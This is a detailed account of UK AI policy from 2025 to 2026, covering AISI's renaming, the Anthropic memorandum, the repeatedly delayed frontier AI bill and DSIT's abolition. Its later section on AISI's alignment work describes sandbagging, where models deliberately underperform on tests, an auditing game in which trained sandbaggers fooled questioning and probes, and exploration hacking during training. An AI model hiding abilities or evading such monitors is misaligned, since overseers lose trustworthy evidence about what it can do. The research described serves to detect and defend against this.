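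Kyle cited some of the institute's findings to argue for testing. He said that in 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. But he assured his audience that testing was not a "barrier to market access" or a "blocker to innovation". He did not mention the promised law or the compulsory testing he had described to peers in November, and the word "legislation" does not appear in the press release, the letter or the written statement either.

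Without the planned law to fix the institute's objectives, Kyle could change its name and narrow its stated scope in a speech. He informed the Commons committee by letter ten days later. Three months before the speech, he had proposed to protect the institute from this sort of decision.

### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day of the Munich speech, the government also published an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Kyle and Amodei had signed it the day before. The agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mostly about using AI in public services and the economy, and discusses safety only briefly.

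The government and Anthropic would explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. The government promised to put public needs, privacy and trust first when designing these services. Anthropic would contribute data from its Economic Index, which uses anonymised Claude conversations to show how people use AI across the economy. Both planned to look for further projects in scientific research, support for start-ups and securing the supply chain for advanced AI.

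In the memorandum's only sentence on AISI, DSIT and Anthropic said they would continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks. The sentence did not commit Anthropic to handing over any particular model, giving access before release or delaying a release if testers found a problem. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and either side could have abandoned it without penalty. The institute's access to Anthropic's models still depended on the company's goodwill. Kyle seemed satisfied with this. He told ITN that the companies were working with the institute voluntarily and were "all engaging very fulsomely".

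The memorandum was not a purchase either. The signatories stated that it did not prejudice future procurement decisions, and Meyer (2025) noted in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* that nobody had mentioned financial terms. The deal was not exclusive, and the government said it would seek others like it. It did lead to more work for Anthropic. DSIT later chose the company to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, beginning with advice for people looking for jobs. Anthropic described that project as building on the memorandum.

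The same department was now testing Anthropic's models, exploring how to use them in public services and, officially, still preparing a law to regulate the company. Governments often deal with one firm in several capacities, but this arrangement gave the department a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It does not show that AISI's scientists were lenient when testing Claude.

### First reactions

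Many of the first critics focused on bias. Birtwistle made this argument most fully, in comments quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* for the trade publication UKAuthority. He accepted that protecting national security was an essential duty and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he said there was still a need to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment, and he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had expressly removed bias from the institute's scope. He pointed out that Bengio's report, which Kyle had quoted in Munich on the dangers of future systems, also described well-established harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations.

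Kyle's economic argument was that people and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that security would earn their trust. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle cited scandals over biased AI systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. If he was right, neglecting bias would slow the adoption that ministers were trying to speed up. The two also disagreed about public opinion, though neither offered a survey as evidence. Kyle had said the new name matched what most people would expect of such an institute, while Birtwistle said the narrower focus was out of step with what the public wanted.

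Full Fact's Dudfield warned in The Independent that if the government stopped looking at the data companies use to train their models, it would leave the decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

Meyer went further than either. He thought the renaming was part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump, and wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok". His article went online before Kyle's speech, which contradicts him on loss of control. His claim was better supported on societal harms. The institute had studied whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited applications for research grants on these subjects. A shift away from this work is hard to reconcile with a promise that nothing would change. Other early reports also overstated the change. Infosecurity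 Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now be "dedicated" to countering cyber threats, although the government's own list put chemical and biological weapons first.

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in the military and intelligence services. She objected that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them, so installing them in defence systems could itself weaken national security. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve such systems before they were ready, and she called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

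The texts support only part of Khlaaf's criticism. The stated purpose of the defence partnership was to find out whether models could help someone with dangerous science, which is not the same as approving them for military use. Her point about independence is stronger and does not depend on her reading of that partnership. She did not mention the Anthropic memorandum, but it supports her point, since the tester's own department signed it as a partnership with industry.

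The government thought the new name described the institute better than the old one had. Kyle told ITN that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, Bhatti agreed that the institute had always been concerned mainly with extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats, but she objected to that focus. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology, and thought that rebranding a body of limited relevance achieved little.

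The accuracy of the new name depends on what "security" means. In 2023 ministers defined "safety" broadly and "security" narrowly, and by those definitions most of the institute's work was safety work and the old name was right. In 2025 they used "security" to cover national security and crime, which describes the research on weapons, hacking and safeguards. That meaning fits loss of control less well, since operators can lose control of a model without an adversary causing it, and it does not fit the careers experiment at all.

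Brad Carson, president of the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that the institute's work had to continue whatever its name was. He argued that a country could not be secure with unsafe AI, and that neglecting national security would make it less safe. In the US, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce a bill that would remove "safety" from the name of the American institute. The institute dropped the word later that year.

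## How the bill was put off again, February 2025 to July 2026

Less than two weeks after Kyle's speech in Munich, the frontier AI bill was delayed again. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, which drew partly on the Guardian, ministers had postponed it until at least the summer of 2025. They feared a backlash from the Trump administration and worried that the bill would make the UK a less attractive place to develop AI.

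The Guardian's sources disagreed about how far the bill had progressed. A senior Labour figure said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another source said a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers were reluctant to introduce it. If the second source was right, the delay was a political choice, and ministers already had a bill when they told MPs in January that they would consult on their proposals "shortly".

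### How copyright became part of the bill

By June the plan had changed, and Kyle intended to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025). The bill would cover copyright as well as safety and take at least another year. Several sources expected the King's Speech opening that session in about May 2026. Tech Monitor took its account from the Guardian, so it is not separate confirmation. But Kyle had told the Commons in May that AI and copyright belonged in a "comprehensive" bill of their own.

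The copyright dispute had begun separately. Developers train their models on text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The government wanted to let them use this material unless the owner opted out, and its consultation on the plan closed in late February. Newspapers and the creative industries campaigned against the plan, as did Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush. They argued that American technology companies would make billions at the expense of British publishers and artists.

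Opponents in the House of Lords turned to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, announced in the 2024 King's Speech, because it was already before them and they could amend it. In early June peers voted for an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose whether they were training on copyrighted works. Ministers rejected it, saying the data bill was the wrong place to settle the question, and so they had to suggest a better one. A government source told the Guardian that the AI bill could be the "vehicle" for settling copyright, and that serious work on this would start after the data bill had passed.

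Ministers also promised an economic impact assessment, a series of technical reports and a cross-party working group. None of this satisfied Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer who led much of the opposition. She said ministers had "shafted the creative industries".

The data bill became law that summer. As the new Act required, Kendall (2025), by then technology secretary, gave Parliament a progress report on the copyright work on 15 December. A full report was due by 18 March 2026. Her department set up four technical working groups on copyright and creative work, covering technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider protections for creators. None dealt with testing frontier models.

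Adding copyright made the bill harder to pass. Kyle's original version would have affected a handful of companies, and he had assured them that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill". The wider version concerned every publisher, record label and newspaper in the country, along with every company that trained a model. It also needed the agreement of the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, whose department represents the creative industries. Amendments have to be relevant to the bill before Parliament, so a bill that covered copyright would have let peers reopen the argument they had just lost.

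The wider bill might have helped the safety provisions pass, because copyright had well-organised supporters in the Lords who wanted legislation soon, whereas model testing had few. In November 2025 a peer who chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers, said that the government's talks on copyright would be meaningless "without a Bill next year".

But that could only work if ministers found a copyright policy they were willing to put in the bill, and they did not. After they published their report in March 2026, a minister told peers that they had "not as yet found a solution that will address all the concerns". In July, Kendall was still referring to a "pause". The dispute over royalties and permissions had held up the proposal to test models for dangerous abilities. Copyright does not explain the earlier delay, though, because the bill had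 already slipped to the summer when the Guardian reported that ministers wanted to add copyright to it.

### Kendall and the end of the comprehensive bill

In September 2025, Starmer replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall, previously the work and pensions secretary. The consultation had still not appeared. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told City AM that companies were rushing to build superintelligence and that "every delay puts us all at risk".

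Most people polled agreed with the campaigners. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. YouGov found that 90% wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models. These figures suggest a law would have been popular, but they do not show whether it would have changed many people's votes.

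On 17 November Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had introduced his own AI bill in 2023, asked the government about its plans. The minister replied that she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In January ministers had promised a consultation shortly, but she now promised only to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations ahead of bringing forward any legislation".

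Kendall was clearer on 3 December, at her first appearance before the Commons technology committee. The chair, Chi Onwurah, asked for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill. Kendall said she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one "big all-encompassing Bill", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). She mentioned measures to help growth, deal with regulatory problems and protect children online. Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no". Hersey (2025) interpreted the answer the same way in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, and reported that Kendall did not expect an overarching bill in the session starting in mid-2026.

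In June, Kyle had planned to expand the manifesto's bill into a comprehensive one, and Kendall's answer ruled that out. But her answer is a poor argument against the original bill, which concerned one specific area and a few companies, and so fitted her own description of the laws she was prepared to consider.

Ministers also routinely replied that the UK already regulated AI. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister responsible, wrote in a parliamentary answer on 18 December, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that data protection, competition and equality law all applied to AI systems. He said the government would act where these laws were not enough. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the department said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by whichever regulator covers the hospital, bank or employer that uses them. Labour had inherited this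 policy from the Conservatives, who had conceded in 2024 that it suited frontier models badly.

More than 100 MPs and peers joined a call for urgent regulation of frontier AI, according to SEC Newgate's *Fake bridge, real consequences*. Miotti called the government's approach "timid" in TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* and thought mandatory safety standards might be needed within two years. Jonathan Berry, AI minister under Sunak, agreed that the law should deal explicitly with systems that pose an existential risk.

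Another critic, Holmes (2026), called in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused" bill that would have covered the whole economy. He argued that innovators, investors and the public needed the certainty of one set of rules. His bill would have been much closer to the "all-encompassing" law that Kendall had ruled out than to Labour's original promise.

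Opponents of a general law cited the EU's AI Act. In the November debate, a peer who advised small AI companies said the Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies and could cost a firm up to €500,000 a year. The minister said the peer had made "an extremely good point". Even if his figures are right, they are a stronger argument against Holmes's proposal than against Labour's, because the costs he described fall on small companies with high-risk systems, and few small companies build frontier models.

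The exchange that came closest to the original bill took place in the Lords on 26 March 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, accepted that regulation should be proportionate but said that superintelligent AI needed some legislation because of the potential for loss of control. Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister, replied that the AI Security Institute was testing models and could advise on the risks, and that it was "uncertain exactly what some of those risks are" (Hansard, 2026). Two years earlier, the Conservatives had given much the same reason for waiting. Uncertainty is a less persuasive objection to compulsory testing, because testing is how a government would reduce it.

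In the same debate, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, said that the government had renamed the institute and shifted its language "from 'safety' to 'growth'". He asked why ministers were so reluctant to put safety duties in a proper AI bill. Lloyd described the safeguards in a different scheme, the AI Growth Lab, and did not answer the question.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

Charles III opened the new session on 13 May 2026. The government's programme contained 37 bills, eight of them left over from the previous session, according to *The UK King's Speech* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. None of them was an AI bill. The 2024 speech had included a sentence about "appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but the official text of the 2026 speech, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), does not mention artificial intelligence.

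Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the bill "conspicuously absent" and contrasted this with the manifesto and the first King's Speech. He noted that ministers had spread digital policy across many other bills, including ones on policing, digital identity and national security. Osborne Clarke's lawyers found no plans for further AI regulation and nothing on AI and copyright, which were the comprehensive bill's two main subjects.

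Of the promises in the table, only the AI Growth Lab led to a bill in the King's Speech.

| Date of promise | What ministers or their sources promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A consultation on the frontier AI bill "shortly" | It did not appear |
| February 2025 | The bill in summer 2025 at the earliest | No bill that summer |
| June 2025 | A "comprehensive" bill in the next session | Not in the King's Speech of May 2026 |
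| December 2025 | A full report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026 | Published in March, with no settled policy |
| March 2026 | A law to establish the AI Growth Lab | In the King's Speech, as part of the Regulating for Growth Bill |

The omission meant that ministers had not publicly committed to a frontier AI law in that session, but it did not rule one out.

Ministers were willing to legislate against technology companies on other issues. By July Kendall was planning to ban social media for under-16s. She told MPs that Parliament had passed a range of new laws on intimate deepfakes, which Labour's manifesto had covered in the other half of its sentence on AI.

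### What the government offered in its place

The AI Growth Lab is a proposed regulatory sandbox in which companies can test products under supervision while the government temporarily relaxes certain rules. DSIT announced it on 21 October 2025 and asked for evidence until 2 January 2026 on which industries to start with, which rules to change and what safeguards to keep, according to techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025). Ministers needed an Act of Parliament for this too, because they cannot normally suspend a law on their own.

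The Regulating for Growth Bill was to give them that power across the economy. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a July guide for businesses, describes the process. Ministers would identify a law that was holding back a new product, then legislate for a sandbox. Companies would apply to join and agree the scope and safeguards with the authorities. They could then sell or use the product in the real market for a limited time, under supervision. Officials could pause or stop the trial if risks emerged. If the product proved safe and effective, ministers could ask to make the change in the law permanent.

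The government planned to use these powers for medicines, self-steering ships and AI. The AI Growth Lab would bring several regulators together to test products that fall under more than one of them. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* (2026) quotes the government's argument that similar schemes in Singapore and Canada had increased investors' confidence and brought products to market sooner. The bill would also strengthen some regulators' duty to consider economic growth and let ministers give them strategic directions.

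This could help a hospital that wanted to try an AI diagnostic tool. Lord Holmes, who wanted a much broader AI law, called the lab "an excellent intervention". But a sandbox can only relax existing rules, and the UK had none on releasing frontier models. Joining would also be voluntary, so developers that stayed out would have no new duties, and those that joined would have them only for the product on trial. Lloyd promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety", but these would only stop the lab from weakening existing protections.

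Kyle had asked for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in his first days in office, and ministers carried it over into the new session. The King said the bill was meant to improve the country's defences against cyber threats. It could affect an AI company that ran infrastructure covered by the law, but its purpose was not to test what a model can do. Osborne Clarke's lawyers included the bill in their guide and still found no plans for further AI regulation in the programme.

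Existing law placed mostly the same duties on frontier developers as on other businesses, such as handling personal data lawfully and competing fairly. The nearest thing to a new duty concerned chatbots. Kendall told MPs in December that the Online Safety Act, the law on harmful content online, covered some AI chatbots but not all, and that she would legislate to fill the gaps if necessary. Such legislation could have bound a company like OpenAI as the provider of a service that children use. Like the other measures offered in place of the bill, it would not have required the company to show AISI a model before release.

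Ministers had a reasonable case for preferring flexible powers to a detailed law. Kendall complained to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July 2026 that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. She said AI chatbots "were not really around" when the debate over it began. A law listing specific dangers of specific models might become outdated in the same way. But Kyle's bill had not depended on such a list, and the testers could have changed their tests as models changed.

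### Compulsory testing lapses and Burnham abolishes DSIT

Work on compulsory testing seems to have gone further than ministers said publicly. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had worked on a plan for compulsory pre-release testing, which later lapsed. This is compatible with what Kendall had told MPs in December, since a duty to submit models for testing could have been one of her "specific areas". The plan had not produced a bill by the King's Speech, and nobody raised it at the hearing on 8 July, although the committee questioned Kendall for almost two hours. When she listed her proudest achievements that day, she named support for British AI companies, the social media ban and her work for women in science and technology.

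By then Starmer's position was weak. Two days after the King's Speech, Osborne Clarke's lawyers noted "turbulence around the Labour Party leadership", and at the July hearing a Labour MP asked Kendall to think ahead to "a possible new northern-minded PM". On 20 July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, was appointing his government.

In his first week, Burnham scrapped the digital identity scheme, even though Starmer's government had announced a bill for it in May's King's Speech. He also abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the AI bill since Labour took office. The government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, explains that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" and that their functions belonged in the departments where they could have most effect.

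AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. The Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services. A new AI Taskforce would lead the overall strategy. Responsibility for science moved to an enlarged business department, and responsibility for online safety moved to the culture department.

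Narayan became minister for AI, in a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. The law firm Akin Gump announced him as the *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), but Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) specified that he would attend Cabinet without being a full member. The change gave AI policy a minister closer to the prime minister, but the institute, the promised law and the government's dealings with the companies no longer came under one Cabinet minister.

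Opinions differed on whether DSIT was a loss. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed its faults as low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress on important policies and too much deference to American technology companies. The Institute for Government warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities would create uncertainty and "lead to a loss of focus", just as the department had recovered from its last reorganisation. Ball thought that by spreading AI policy across the government, Burnham might have left nobody able to take charge of it. One consultant who worked closely with officials told Ball that he expected to get nothing done before September or October.

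The practical problems lasted at least that long. Two weeks after the announcement, Onwurah's committee wrote to three secretaries of state because ministers had not explained who would do what, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. The ministers' breakdown of responsibilities did not become public until September. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, would control AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while Lord Vallance would chair the taskforce. Cyber security had gone to Nandy, and a "small number of policy areas" still had no department.

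The body that would test models under the frontier AI bill was now in a different department from the minister in charge of attracting AI investment. In theory, the Cabinet Office could press for a law without also having to promote the industry, but it would still need the agreement of the rest of the Cabinet, including Reynolds.

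## Alignment research at the institute after the renaming, February 2025 to December 2026

AISI kept working on alignment after Kyle renamed it, although Meyer wrote at the time that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok". Within a month of the renaming it was hiring for an alignment team, and by the end of 2026 it had published a research agenda, funded alignment research in eight countries and warned the prime minister that alignment remained unsolved. It is less clear whether alignment kept its share of the institute's effort, because few published figures separate it from the rest of the work.

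### Money, staff and leadership

Few of the figures on AISI's size measure the same thing before and after February 2025.

| Measure | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Initial £100 million for the taskforce, April 2023 | £500 million in the 2026 Budget, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review, with no separate figure for AISI |
| Staff | More than 30 technical staff, May 2024 | About 100 employees of all kinds, May 2026 |
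| Leadership | Ian Hogarth, chair; Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist; Jade Leung, chief technology officer | Adam Beaumont, director, December 2025; Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors, November 2026 |
| Research grants | Up to £200,000 each for "systemic" safety, October 2024 | Up to £1 million each for alignment, July 2025 |

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the £500 million would go towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much of this money, or of the Spending Review money, AISI would receive. Most of the £500 million could go to cyber defence and public services, and the part for testing might not fund any alignment research.

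The £100 million from 2023 is also a poor baseline, because it had to fund the taskforce's work outside safety as well. The only large sum clearly meant for alignment is AISI's grant fund, which had reached £27 million by February 2026, with part of the money coming from companies and charities.

AISI's staff grew, but the figures don't show how much of that growth was in research. Its technical team had more than 30 people in May 2024, while the figure of roughly 100 that The Star reported two years later covers all employees. They came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI called itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research in *Our Research Agenda*, in May 2025.

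AISI's top management changed more than once after the renaming, but Irving, chief scientist since at least October 2024, was still in the post when AISI launched its alignment grants in July 2025.

### A new team for alignment

On 11 March 2025, less than a month after Kyle's speech in Munich, AISI warned that the gap between what AI could do and the available protections was "growing fast". It was recruiting for three teams. The Safeguards Analysis team would work on misuse, and the Control and Alignment teams would work on the risk of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems.

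Control researchers address that risk by assuming that a model may try to do something harmful and looking for ways to stop it, such as monitoring its actions or limiting what it can reach. Alignment researchers want to build a model that does not try. Control may be more practical in the short term, but it depends on the monitors keeping up with the model's abilities.

In an April talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), a researcher on the alignment team, described the team as new. The team did not start AISI's work on loss of control, which predates February 2025, but a government that wanted to abandon alignment would hardly have let the institute recruit for it. AISI may well have planned the team before the renaming, but if so, the renaming did not stop it.

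AISI published its research agenda on 6 May. The introduction used language close to the government's, presenting AI as central to economic growth and research on risk as a way to earn public trust. The agenda gave alignment a prominent place. techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, summarised the agenda's three areas as the most pressing risks, better evaluations, and "AI alignment and control". UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported that AISI was putting more emphasis on technical solutions. This went beyond the testing it had been best known for, which can reveal that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safer.

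The next day, AISI's alignment team published its own aims. It wanted to reduce the risk from AI systems that act by themselves, could cause "egregious harm" by doing so, and are not under human control. This is narrower than alignment in general, which would also cover a chatbot that flatters its users or ignores their instructions. The team wrote, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

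They also wrote about risks to "safety and security" together. Kyle had allowed for this in February, when he told MPs that risks might come from the models themselves. In practice AISI used "security", the new word in its name, to cover alignment as well as crime and national defence.

### Safety cases

Much of the team's method depends on the safety case, which AISI defined in August 2024 as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting for training or use. The developer states what it believes about the system, gives its reasons and supplies evidence for each one. Safety cases predate modern AI, and AISI took a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. AISI also noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included some form of safety case in their plans for highly capable models.

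The simplest argument is that a model cannot cause the harm in question. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber abilities. A developer using it can rely mainly on evaluations, because a model that fails well-designed hacking tests is probably incapable of dangerous hacking.

That argument stops working once the model passes the tests. The developer then has to show that safeguards will prevent the harm, or that the model will not cause it even though it could. Evidence for the second claim is much harder to find, because good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. AISI had anticipated this, and in August 2024 it planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. It published further papers on safety cases on 10 February 2025, four days before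 it changed its name.

The alignment team began using safety cases to organise research. Its researchers take a promising approach to alignment and write out the argument that would have to hold for it to make a system safe. They break the argument into smaller claims and look for any that nobody can yet support. Where possible, they restate each gap as a problem in an established field such as theoretical computer science, so that specialists can work on it without first becoming experts in AI safety. Different groups can then work on separate gaps at the same time, some with mathematical proofs and others with experiments.

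Pfau used debate as an example. Debate is a method for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check themselves. Pfau said existing methods were inadequate for this, even before considering models that only pretend to be aligned. In a debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person or a weaker system judges between them. This is meant to help the judge recognise mistakes it could not find alone, because the opposing system points them out. Irving helped propose the method in 2018, before he joined AISI.

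A safety case built on debate depends on several conditions. Honest answers must have the advantage over clever false ones, even when the judge makes mistakes. Training must produce a system that uses the honest strategy. This might fail through "exploration hacking", where a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training never reinforces it. The system must also stay honest once people are using it. A theorist might prove something about the first condition, but the others need experiments on real models.

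The method makes clear what researchers do not know, which is useful in a field where people often disagree about what would count as progress. But a sketch with open gaps does not show that any model is safe. A sketch can also omit a necessary claim, in which case researchers could fill every listed gap and still have an unsafe system.

### An experiment with models that hide their abilities

A study AISI published in December 2025 shows how difficult it can be to support even the simpler kind of safety case. The study used an "auditing game" to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If models can do this without being caught, failing a hacking test is no longer good evidence that a model cannot hack.

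The researchers worked as two opposing teams. The red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in certain conditions, to simulate a model that hides its abilities (known as sandbagging). The blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging. It could question the models, examine their internal workings or train them further to see whether their scores improved.

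The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Questioning a model failed when it convincingly imitated a weaker one. Probes, simple statistical tools for reading a model's internal activity, were more promising, but the red team could train a model in ways that made the probes give wrong results.

Further training was the best way to recover hidden abilities, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The advice to developers was to train a model this way before measuring its abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

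Five models are a small sample, and the researchers had trained them to sandbag. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might be easier or harder to detect. Even after detecting it, the developer would still have to produce a model that does not sandbag. The study is partly evaluation and partly alignment research, which is one reason it is hard to divide AISI's work between the two.

### The Alignment Project

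AISI also funded alignment research by others. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international grant programme. Its initial partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project*.

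The £15 million was a large sum for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The comparison slightly overstates the UK's contribution, because the £15 million was a programme total from several partners, whereas the $12 million was one funder's spending in one year. Irving said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

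AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants a choice of two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. AISI had assigned these two approaches, control and alignment, to separate teams in March.

The programme drew on subjects including computational complexity theory, cryptography, information theory, cognitive science and test design, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak checker can verify the work of a much more powerful solver, which is close to the problem that debate is meant to solve. Universities, start-ups, non-profit organisations and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. Successful applicants would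 also get cloud computing credits, access to venture capital and help from AISI's researchers.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, and AISI had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). If the whole sum went to those projects, the average grant would be about £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase since the launch. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several private funders had also joined.

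Some of the money therefore came from companies whose models AISI tests. The companies had good reason to contribute because they need the results, and their money paid for research that a government institute might not have been able to afford alone. It also gave AISI another reason to stay on good terms with them, as the memorandum with Anthropic had done for DSIT. The project's advisory board offered some protection because most of its seven members were academics, including Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, although one worked at Google DeepMind.

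Ministers justified the grants partly on economic grounds. Narayan called a lack of trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research addressed this directly. In Munich, Kyle had made the same argument for security. Alignment research did well under a government preoccupied with growth, probably because it needed no new law, imposed no duties on the companies and could be presented as a way of getting more people to use their products.

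In February the government promised a second round of grants for that summer, and AISI's website repeated the expectation. By August AISI had changed the notice in *The Alignment Project* to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason in the notice. The abolition of DSIT in July may have disrupted the plans, or AISI may have decided to use its staff and money differently. The change is the clearest sign of any retreat from alignment work, and it came well over a year after the renaming.

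Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called AISI's technical staff its "most critical asset" and warned against overstretching them, for example by turning the institute into a research funder. They wanted AISI to develop ambitious research of its own with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which was already a partner in the Alignment Project. Their concern about staff is reasonable, because AISI's scientists also mentor its grant recipients. But an institute of about 100 people cannot cover complexity theory, cryptography and cognitive science by itself, and grants are a cheap way to get help from people who would never join the civil service.

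### How much of the work was about alignment

AISI's online publication list gives a rough idea of the balance between its cyber and alignment research. Between the grant announcement in February 2026 and the end of July, AISI published at least eight posts about the cyber abilities of AI models or their use in cyber defence. At least five posts from the same months were about whether models act against people's intentions or whether people can still supervise them, including one on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

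The number of posts is a poor measure of effort, since a short cyber evaluation and a year of theoretical work might each produce one. The list does rule out the claim that security work replaced alignment research entirely, and it lends some support to the weaker claim that security drew effort away from alignment. Cyber security had become AISI's most visible subject by 2026, and if the institute had limited staff and a growing number of models to test, alignment could have received less attention without anyone cancelling a project.

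Models became much better at hacking during this period, and the institute would probably have spent more time on cyber under its old name too, so even a clear shift towards the subject would not prove that the renaming caused it. Cyber-attacks and loss of control had both been in its remit since 2023. Nobody can say how much alignment research the institute would have done without the renaming, but the alignment team and the grants are hard to explain if ministers had meant the renaming to end that work.

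### The directors' letter of November 2026

AISI made its most prominent statement on the subject in a letter to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), described in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* how companies were using AI to speed up AI research. The next day, Burnham had the four-page letter published and called for an international agreement.

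The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

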